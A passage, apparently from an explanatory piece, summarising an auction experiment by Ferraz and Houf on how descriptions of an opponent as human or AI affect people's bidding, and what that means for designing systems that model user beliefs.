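- Mentioning "an AI", or an AI trained to imitate humans, had no detectable effect.

Playing against an AI agent lowered the price by about 9 more points, regardless of what people had read. The size of this drop depends on how the researchers built their agents, which had learned from recorded human games and did not adapt to the person playing.

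The effect of the descriptions is puzzling because people didn't entirely believe them. Of the participants told that their opponent was certainly human, 61 per cent guessed afterwards that it had been an AI, though they may have changed their minds during the 30 rounds. Ferraz and Houf suggest that people become competitive when their opponent might be human, but see no point in pressing an advantage against an optimal machine. This fits an exploratory analysis, in which the descriptions mainly changed how often people raised their bids when already ahead. However, the researchers assigned descriptions to whole sessions rather than individuals, so other differences between sessions may have contributed.

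Listeners in the earlier music experiment also changed their behavior when the researchers changed only the description of the algorithm. A designer who includes an inner bandit in a model of the user is guessing what the user believes about the system, and a sentence on the screen can change that belief. The guess would be more likely to be right if the user were told accurately how the system chooses its questions. Telling the user only that the system is an AI may not be enough, since that label had no detectable effect in the auction.
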